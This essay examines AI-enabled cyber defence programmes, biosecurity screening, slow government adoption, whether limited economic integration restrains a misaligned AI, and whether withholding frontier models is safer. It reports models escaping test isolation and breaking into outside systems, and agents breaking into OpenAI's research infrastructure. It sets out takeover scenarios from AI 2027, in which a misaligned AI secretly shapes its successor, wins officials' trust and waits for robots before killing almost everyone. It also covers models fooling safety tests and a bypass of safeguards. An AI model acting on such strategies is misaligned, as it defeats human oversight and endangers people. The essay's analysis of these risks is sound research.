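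Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number. Its policy is normally to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed. It was also probably not counting repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them. It expected many more patches soon.

Later figures can be used to test that expectation, but only for flaws of all severities combined. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's totals for 22 May to a security mailing list. The dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

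| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Patches grew by a larger percentage than reports, so Anthropic was partly right about the timing. But the 90 days for everything it had reported by 22 May ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those early reports, they would have covered only about 39 per cent of them. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

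The real backlog is smaller because some of the reports need no patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and these may include false alarms. But a patch protects nobody until users install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation.

Outsiders have questioned the figures. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic has since begun publishing details of individual flaws once their disclosure period ends. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers about five months into the project. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as serious and the maintainers 51.3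 per cent, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56 per cent of Claude's serious ratings. That is a little below the 62 per cent that outside checkers had confirmed in May.

Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 patches while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202. He doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of checked findings were valid, partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weaker than it looks, because an entry can also count as withdrawn when someone edits its details and creates a new entry, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. But Anthropic uses "valid" generously, to include flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five findings, and only one was a real vulnerability.

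Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of a scanning product called Claude Security used a weaker, public model to patch over 2,100 flaws. They had the authority to change the code and staff whose job was to fix it. Early access to a better model therefore seems to help most where someone already pays for repairs. Many open-source projects that companies depend on have nobody paying for them.

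### OpenAI's programme for defenders

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, for which OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits. Verified defenders can use OpenAI's main models for common security work, and a smaller group can use specialised models for tasks such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September, about ten times the size of Glasswing.

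OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an attempt to address the shortage of people to fix software flaws. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review every finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write the patch and the tests. In the first 19 projects, they found hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI gives no exact totals, so we can't tell whether the extra help led to a larger share of flaws being fixed than in Glasswing.

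One small result is better evidence that a head start can work. During safety tests, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams that had registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. Presumably the patch disabled attacks that at least some of them had already built around the same flaw.

OpenAI's largest totals are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that the company's scanning tool had examined 30,000 codebases by June and classified more than 500,000 findings as fixed. The classification was automatic, and most of the findings could be minor bugs.

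By November, AI could draft repairs cheaply as well. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that would each let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and drafted a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. In June, a similar effort had produced 24 working attacks of this kind. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, notes that the new patches were drafts for people to review.

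Linux is a hopeful case because its maintainers have been able to fix flaws faster. TechSpot (2026) reports that each new version of the Linux kernel now fixes close to 2,000 published flaws, after several years at about 500. But many companies pay people to work on Linux, so a project run by two volunteers is unlikely to quadruple its output.

### Who counts as a defender?

A developer that gives defenders a head start has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The lowest covers work such as analysing malicious software, and is open to individuals who prove their identity. The middle level, for up to 75 users, is open to applications from testing firms and in-house teams that attack systems with permission. They need evidence such as an accreditation or credit for a flaw they found. The highest level, for up to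 25 users, covers testing systems like power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government.

These rules are sensible protection against impostors, but they favour organisations that are already secure. Even the lowest level requires multi-factor login and access keys that the organisation replaces at least weekly, and stricter rules take effect on 15 December. A large bank probably does this already, but a small water company with one computer technician may not, even though it has more to gain from the help.

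Access to the strongest models was also limited to a small group. When Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. In the meantime, members' fixes protect outsiders who use the same software and install the fixes. But members' early access doesn't help a school if the flaw is in an old program that no member maintains.

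To reach more defenders, OpenAI and Anthropic now supply a model's results without access to the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security firms using the company's models on behalf of customers, who don't get direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) makes the same distinction between results and access. A customer might receive a suggested patch but have no way to ask for an attack program. This approach looks promising because a hospital doesn't need its own AI specialists, and a criminal who gets into the hospital's account gains less. But a precise description of a flaw is still useful to an attacker, so the companies have to make sure that customers scan only code they are entitled to examine.

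Defenders also need more than access to a model. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes operators of essential services as short of money, staff and time. OpenAI has promised such defenders $1 billion in help, which it wants them to use within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that this help consists of credits, access and training, not cash. A utility can't use credits to replace a twenty-year-old pump controller. OpenAI is also paying for training and hands-on support, including a pilot with a body that shares threat information among US states, towns and public hospitals, but it hasn't published any results from that pilot yet.

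Defenders outside the United States also have to worry that the US government could cut off their access to AI models. In 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export-control rules. Mythos 5 was back in use by August, but an electricity company in another country now has good reason not to build its defences around such a model.

### How long does a head start last?

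Admitting more defenders makes a leak more likely. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39 per cent with 50 members and 87 per cent with 200. This sort of leak is far less serious than theft of the model itself, because the developer can block a stolen account once it notices the misuse.

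Other people may also find the same flaws while the flaws await repair. According to VulnCheck, a company called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. If outsiders, some of them criminals, had a 1 per cent chance each month of rediscovering any given flaw, they would find about 260 of the 4,458 in Anthropic's backlog within six months.

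The PHP flaws of October involved both of these risks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post from that month reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and that another company, Wiz, found it independently. OpenAI, the maintainers and firms such as Cloudflare then spent two months preparing repairs and other protections, but attackers made their first attempts before the patch came out.

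A head start ends when someone releases a comparable model without adequate safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have a comparable model within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI needed much less time, releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders about 11 weeks after Glasswing began. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the model scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of working with known software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

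That didn't end the head start, because OpenAI restricted its model too. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because nobody can control who uses them, and they lag behind closed models by only about half a year. TechSpot reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, has already helped researchers find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source software. So the ability to find such flaws had spread well beyond Glasswing by the time maintainers had patched an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

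A few months was long enough for the largest software companies to find and fix hundreds of serious flaws, but too short for much open-source software. Those projects would gain more from engineers who could start repairs before the next model exists than from another six months of early access, so money for repairs may matter more than the release date. Anthropic has moved in this direction with a $35 million fund for open-source security, but that money, too, takes the form of credits.

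### Biology, forecasting and safety research

Some defences have little use in an attack, so nobody has to decide who should have access to them. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. Many already do this voluntarily, and free screening software exists. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins to evade screening software. They spent months working with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The improved tools detected about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

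DNA screening tools therefore work and have been successfully repaired, although the researchers assessed the toxins only by computer, without making them. But much of the world has no law requiring screening, so a buyer can look for a company that doesn't do it.

Outbreak detection is also in use. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tests volunteers and aircraft waste water at airports, which has given early warning of new coronavirus variants. This testing works for known viruses. Researchers at the Nucleic Acid Observatory are trying to recognise unfamiliar ones by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage, but this is at the pilot stage, and governments would have to pay for it for years before it detected anything.

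Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a broader proposal in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025). The proposal is to speed up uses of AI that help people foresee dangers, negotiate, check that others are keeping an agreement, and do safety research. General models will improve anyway, but preparing the right data and product in advance could make a useful forecasting tool available months earlier.

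Researchers have tested a few of these uses. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups that disagree about politics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. On ForecastBench, which continually compares forecasts by people and AI, the best human forecasters were still ahead in October 2025, and its makers projected that AI would match them around late 2026. Forethought's plan also includes using AI to help rival governments reach an agreement. This is still a proposal, and neither result shows that AI can do it when both governments have reasons to bluff.

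Laboratories and some governments already fund safety research. In 2025, Anthropic tested AI agents that search another model for hidden faults. In an exercise with a deliberately flawed model, a single agent identified the underlying fault in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The same agents can also help to build stronger models, which makes it difficult to do safety research first. A laboratory brings safety research forward only if it gives that work a larger share of its computing power than it otherwise would, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

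### Governments that adopt late

Governments have to respond to all of these dangers, and many are slow to adopt AI themselves. Another Forethought paper, *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies. If the gap widens, officials may be unable to analyse a fast-moving threat or oversee companies that use far better tools. They might also have to adopt AI during a crisis, with no time to test it or train anyone.

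Vaintrob also warns of the opposite danger, that careless adoption could put unsafe systems in charge of important work or let whoever controls the AI influence government decisions. She therefore recommends combining simpler purchasing rules with more technical staff and better testing. She also wants organisations outside the federal government to build some of the same capacity in case the government fails to modernise.

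Bringing in defensive and beneficial uses first is mostly a proposal, but governments have begun paying for parts of it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their chatbots for $1, which temporarily removed price as an obstacle. Purchasing rules and old computer systems still hinder adoption, and agencies need staff who can tell whether the tools work.

In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants reported that an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence that such savings made staff more productive. Drafting emails faster may also do little to help a government handle an emergency. An official deciding whether to shut down a power network during a cyberattack needs a tool that staff have already tested on that network, so buying a licence on the day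 of the attack won't be enough.

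## Does limited integration into the economy restrain a misaligned AI?

Slow adoption of AI leaves a hospital worse off when criminals use AI against it, but it might protect the hospital from a misaligned AI, because a system that controls no pumps, payments or patient records can do little damage with them. In an economy that has barely adopted AI, a misaligned system would lack access to accounts, money and machines, and would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Few people would rely on its decisions, so people could still overrule it.

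These restraints protect against some outcomes better than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose meaningful influence over the future. An AI that needs human workers has a reason not to kill everyone, but it also has a reason to keep people working under its control. Its dependence on people therefore protects them better against extinction than against disempowerment.

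### Access to accounts, money and machines

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats an AI system's access as something governments and companies can already manage. It considers where and for what purpose people use the system, what resources the system could act through (its affordances), and what people authorise it to do with them (its permissions). For example, an AI that drafts letters for an electricity company may have an email account but need a clerk's approval to send anything. If the company never connects it to the grid's controls, it can't directly open a switch, whatever its goals are.

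Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, supports the view that limited integration restrains a misaligned AI in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. The AI would need extinction as an objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to keep operating without them. Limited integration keeps the AI from controlling physical systems and makes it harder for it to operate without people, but does much less to prevent persuasion.

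*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against withholding models, but accepts that an AI would need more capability to take over from inside one company than after a typical public release. A widely used system may already be running in banks, ministries and factories, with access its users gave it. A system inside one company would have to escape the company's control or get employees to act for it, then acquire money and machines while other people tried to stop it.

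This higher threshold buys time while the AI's capability lies between the two levels. If *C*<sub>public</sub> is the capability needed after public release, *C*<sub>inside</sub> the capability needed from inside a company, and *g* the yearly gain in capability, then

$$\text{years gained} = \frac{C_{\text{inside}} - C_{\text{public}}}{g}$$

Nobody has measured either threshold. But if the difference between them equaled a year of progress at today's speed, and AI research then became ten times as fast, the restraint would last about five weeks.

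The post also expresses doubt that a company could keep such a system unreleased. The system might outmanoeuvre people in the political struggle over its release, or escape and run on computers elsewhere. Thieves might also steal the model and release it. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had reached real outside systems during tests, so limiting a model's release does not guarantee that it is isolated.

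An AI without a bank account can also try to persuade someone who has one to help it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances and permissions. Machines that no AI currently operates could be vulnerable too. RAND warns that a single software update might be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

Average figures for AI adoption can hide places where AI has a lot of access. Most firms might give AI almost no authority while one cloud company lets it administer the servers that thousands of them use. A misaligned AI with control of those servers would still need to take many more steps to control power stations or armies, and someone might notice at each step. Limited access is therefore probably a serious obstacle for a moderately capable system, but a weak one for a system much better than people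 at hacking and persuasion.

Stix and colleagues don't expect access to stay limited, because companies and governments gain from giving AI more important work and wider permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access to cause a loss of control if they were misaligned or simply malfunctioned. Solving alignment therefore wouldn't remove the danger entirely. Their argument is theoretical and includes no numerical probabilities. Like *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, they recommend keeping permissions to a minimum, which would limit the damage from both kinds of failure.

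### Power, chips and repair

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an AI Impacts essay about transformative AI (TAI), points out that people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. The chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can carry out each step in making new ones. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship. A capable AI might work all this out by itself, but the essay argues that it would have to test its ability to rebuild the whole supply chain before killing everyone, or else risk its own survival on untested skills.

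The argument that limited integration would restrain a misaligned AI assumes that the AI cares about its long-term survival and judges its own abilities well. An AI with a short-term goal might not care whether its chips still worked in six years, and an overconfident one might attack too early. Either could kill a great many people before it failed.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has tried to define when AI would stop depending on people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots that could keep making more copies of itself if every human died. This definition depends on deployment as well as capability, so limited integration directly delays self-sufficiency. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them all, the AI might not be able to build and deploy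 the robots it needed before the power failed.

But an AI could become dangerous well before that point. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep a hostile AI running. In the same piece, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, doubts that the number will fall so far, because many jobs need someone on the spot for the 1 per cent of the work that a robot can't do. A mine in Chile that supplies a necessary material, for example, would still need someone there.

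Lee also accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't tolerate this, but they could refuse only if they knew it was happening. An engineer who gets a routine order to repair a transformer has little reason to ask whether a person or an AI issued it, or what the electricity is for.

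### Waiting for the robots

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures, describes how an AI might overcome its dependence on people by being useful to them. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". Agent-5 therefore gives excellent advice, gains the trust of senior officials and accepts each new responsibility they offer.

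In the race ending of AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans the factories and human workers build them. Agent-5 directs its workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. Agent-5 and its Chinese rival then agree on a joint successor, which waits until mid-2030, when robots can do all the work it needs, before it kills almost everyone.

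The scenario partly supports the view that limited integration restrains a misaligned AI, since the risk of being shut down keeps Agent-5 from an open coup in 2027. It also suggests how that restraint could end, with governments and investors voluntarily handing over more and more control because the robots are profitable and each country fears falling behind the other.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly argues, in reply to Vermeer, that an AI would not need to hurry once people had lost control. Before then, waiting is risky for the AI because researchers might discover its aims, retrain it or build a rival. A long wait therefore favours the AI only if it can hide for that long, or if people become so dependent on it that they no longer dare to switch it off.

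### How quickly could robots replace people?

The robotics industry is currently far from able to make a million humanoid robots a month. Humanoids have arms and legs and could do a wide range of human jobs. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027.

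| Humanoid production | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| Actual production in 2025 | about 16,000 |
| Most that the current supply of parts allows | about 500,000 |
| End of 2030, clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million |
| End of 2030, plausible | 5–10 million |

Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. If that continued, total production in 2028 would be about a million (16,000 × 2<sup>6</sup>). *AI 2027* has production reaching a rate of 12 million a year by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb.

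The comparison isn't exact, because *AI 2027* includes many kinds of robots, and the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build more robots. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI directs the work and robots build many of the factories. So their figures are a good guide to the early years of an expansion, but a poor guide to what an AI could do after that.

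Production alone doesn't determine how many people robots could replace. Lee puts much weight on durability, since a robot that needs factory repairs after a week is of little use. With steady production, the number of working robots levels off at

$$\text{working robots} = \text{yearly production} \times \text{average working life in years}$$

Suppose factories made 7.5 million humanoid robots a year, and each did the work of four people by running around the clock. If the robots lasted two years, there would eventually be 15 million, doing the work of 60 million people. If they lasted a month, there would never be more than about 625,000, doing the work of 2.5 million people. Only the robots that lasted two years could replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess.

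If good robots existed, firms would have strong reasons to buy them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that replaced one person's 40-hour week would take 25 weeks, and longer with repairs and supervision, but most firms would still consider that a very good investment. AI's integration into the economy could then go from limited to extensive within a few years.

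Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. She expects companies in the AI industry to take no more than a couple of years to adopt new AI capabilities, because they already automate whatever they can and sell little directly to consumers. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He cites a company whose delivery robots seemed ready for widespread use six years ago but still aren't widely used, although their hardware needed no obvious breakthrough.

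Much of their disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then because it is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* also treats knowing which machines to build as the open question, and estimates that making them at scale would take only a few years.

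In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it can just barely keep the industry producing without people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way. An AI that had just reached adequacy in making chips and power could survive without people but would produce far less, so it would still gain from keeping them at work. By supremacy, it would gain nothing from their work, so dependence on people would no longer restrain it.

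The Independent reports that AI Futures lengthened its timeline at the end of December 2025, when project leader Daniel Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. But the scenario's main argument is about the order in which people would hand over their work, so a later date doesn't refute it.

### Reliance on its decisions

An AI can act in the physical world without robots if people do what it recommends. Where few people rely on AI, someone normally checks a recommendation before acting on it, and knows how to do the job if the system is switched off. Limited integration preserves both protections, but only for decisions that people still make themselves.

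*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only talk. It concludes that the system gains power as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's answers affect how fast this happens. Suppose an AI recommends which loans a bank should approve. In the first month, an official examines every recommendation. A year later, after hundreds of good ones, the official approves each one in a few seconds. The AI's permissions haven't changed, but it now effectively decides who gets a loan. A safety test before launch of whether any single answer could do much harm would have missed this.

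The user in an earlier example who stopped checking after 58 good answers was behaving sensibly, but people also stop for less rational reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a clinical study, after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it. People can therefore lose some of their ability to overrule AI fairly soon after an economy begins to adopt it.

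A misaligned AI also doesn't need most people to rely on it. In *AI 2027*, access to Agent-5 is still expensive and restricted when it becomes a trusted adviser to cabinet members and military leaders. Statistics on AI use would show little of this influence. *AI 2027* claims that the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Whether limited integration restrains a misaligned AI therefore depends less on how many firms use AI than on whether the few people who control armies, power networks and AI companies still get independent advice.

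### When integration is the danger

None of these restraints would help much if people lost control without any AI plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture.

The argument starts with why societies serve human interests. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed as workers, customers and taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms therefore have to attract workers and please customers, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

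If AI did most of the work, wages would fall and workers would lose bargaining power. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation, making them richer still. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between the institutions that use AI.

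People might not feel poorer while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people keep or even increase their wealth but lose their share of economic influence. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year and people's total income by 2 per cent, after 20 years their income would be 49 per cent higher, but their share of the economy would have fallen to 22 per cent of what it was. In the more extreme case of "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

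Slow diffusion directly delays harm that comes from AI replacing people, rather than from a hostile system waiting for an opportunity. A country where AI does 5 per cent of the work still needs its workers, however capable the best model is. But some of the harm can begin before AI is widely used. If students expect AI to take over a profession, they may stop training for it, and employers may stop teaching it. The profession then has fewer skilled people when AI arrives, which gives employers more reason to automate.

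The main criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička considers implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, and the conflict could redirect or reverse AI adoption, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

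Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to fail because the pressures reinforce each other. For example, voters might use the state to protect jobs while companies used their money to change the state's policy. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would follow automatically, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A serious social conflict over AI could also do great harm. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions to AI isn't disempowerment as long as people can still revoke its authority, replace it and change the rules.

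How well resistance works therefore depends largely on when it happens. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so strikes become less effective as AI takes over the strikers' work. Slow diffusion gives opponents of AI more years with this leverage, but they may see little reason to use it while AI has replaced few of them and most are getting richer.

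## Is it safer to keep the strongest models inside the laboratories?

Most firms still give AI little authority, but the laboratories that build it let it do a growing share of their research. A laboratory that withholds its strongest model keeps criminals from using it and other organisations from depending on it. But the laboratory usually keeps using the model to build the next one. Withholding the model makes people safer only if what outsiders could do with it is more dangerous than what it does inside the laboratory.

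### The withheld models of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using Claude Mythos internally |
| 7 April | Selected partners get Claude Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | A US directive leads Anthropic to switch both models off |
| 26 June | Selected organisations get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners |
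| 30 June | The US government lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down part of its training system after finding that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts Astra, an unreleased model, inside the company |
| 24 November | Axios reports a debate about never releasing some models |

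On 2 June, Anthropic said it could not release Mythos-level abilities to everyone without much stronger safeguards against misuse, which no developer it knew of had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, after Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Fable 5 passed some questions on sensitive topics to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The public therefore got these abilities, with restrictions, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff.

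That release lasted three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, and the company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted its controls after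 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol in a restricted preview to 20 partners approved by Washington, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). It was responding to a request, not an order. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI complied with the request but did not want such a process to become the default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 was the first leading American model to go through a government access process. The public waited 13 days for it.

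These delays were short, and everyone involved expected a release, but by November some no longer expected one. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. An unreleased version of Claude had already helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many staff hold each view.

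### Harm before and after release

Little is publicly known about harm from models that companies first withheld and then released. Anthropic had heard of no harm resulting from a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards when it switched the model off, but the model had been public for only three days. The closest case since then is the PHP flaw that a security company found with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that company was helping the maintainers, and most of the later attacks on PHP apparently failed. The criminal who attacked print-management software in August used a cheap open-weight model, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have withheld.

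A few quiet months are weak evidence that release was safe, because attackers rarely reveal which model they used. That evidence also applies only to models with safeguards, since nobody has released Mythos to the public without them.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't necessarily stop it from affecting people outside the laboratory. The best-documented harm came from models that only the laboratory could use. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards reduced to reveal their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, its agents escaped from test environments,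 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

### How a model could shape its successor

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that checking a model before release is too late, because the AI that helped build it may already have shaped its goals. The post therefore treats internal use as the decisive step, even though a takeover would come after release. It describes a cycle in which a company uses an AI internally to build a more capable one, then releases the successor, which takes over if its goals favor doing so and it is capable enough. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

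A made-up example illustrates why the timing matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the first model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model passes its goals on 80 per cent of the time. Safety tests catch 70 per cent of misaligned models at the first stage but only 10 per cent of their successors, which are better at appearing safe. If the laboratory tests only the successor, the chance of releasing a misaligned one is

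$$0.10 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \approx 7\%$$

If the laboratory also tests the first model, and doesn't use it for research if it fails, the chance falls to

$$0.10 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \approx 2\%$$

Most of that gain disappears if the first model can fool its tests too. The argument also holds only if the AI has real discretion in research. An AI has many chances to influence its successor's goals if it writes the training data or judges the results, but few if it only runs experiments that people have designed.

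If all this is right, withholding a model offers little protection against this danger. It doesn't follow that delaying release does harm, because a laboratory could release a model and start using it for research on the same day, and the successor would be no safer. The claim that withholding makes things worse depends on the post's other arguments, about what the rest of society loses.

### How much research agents already do

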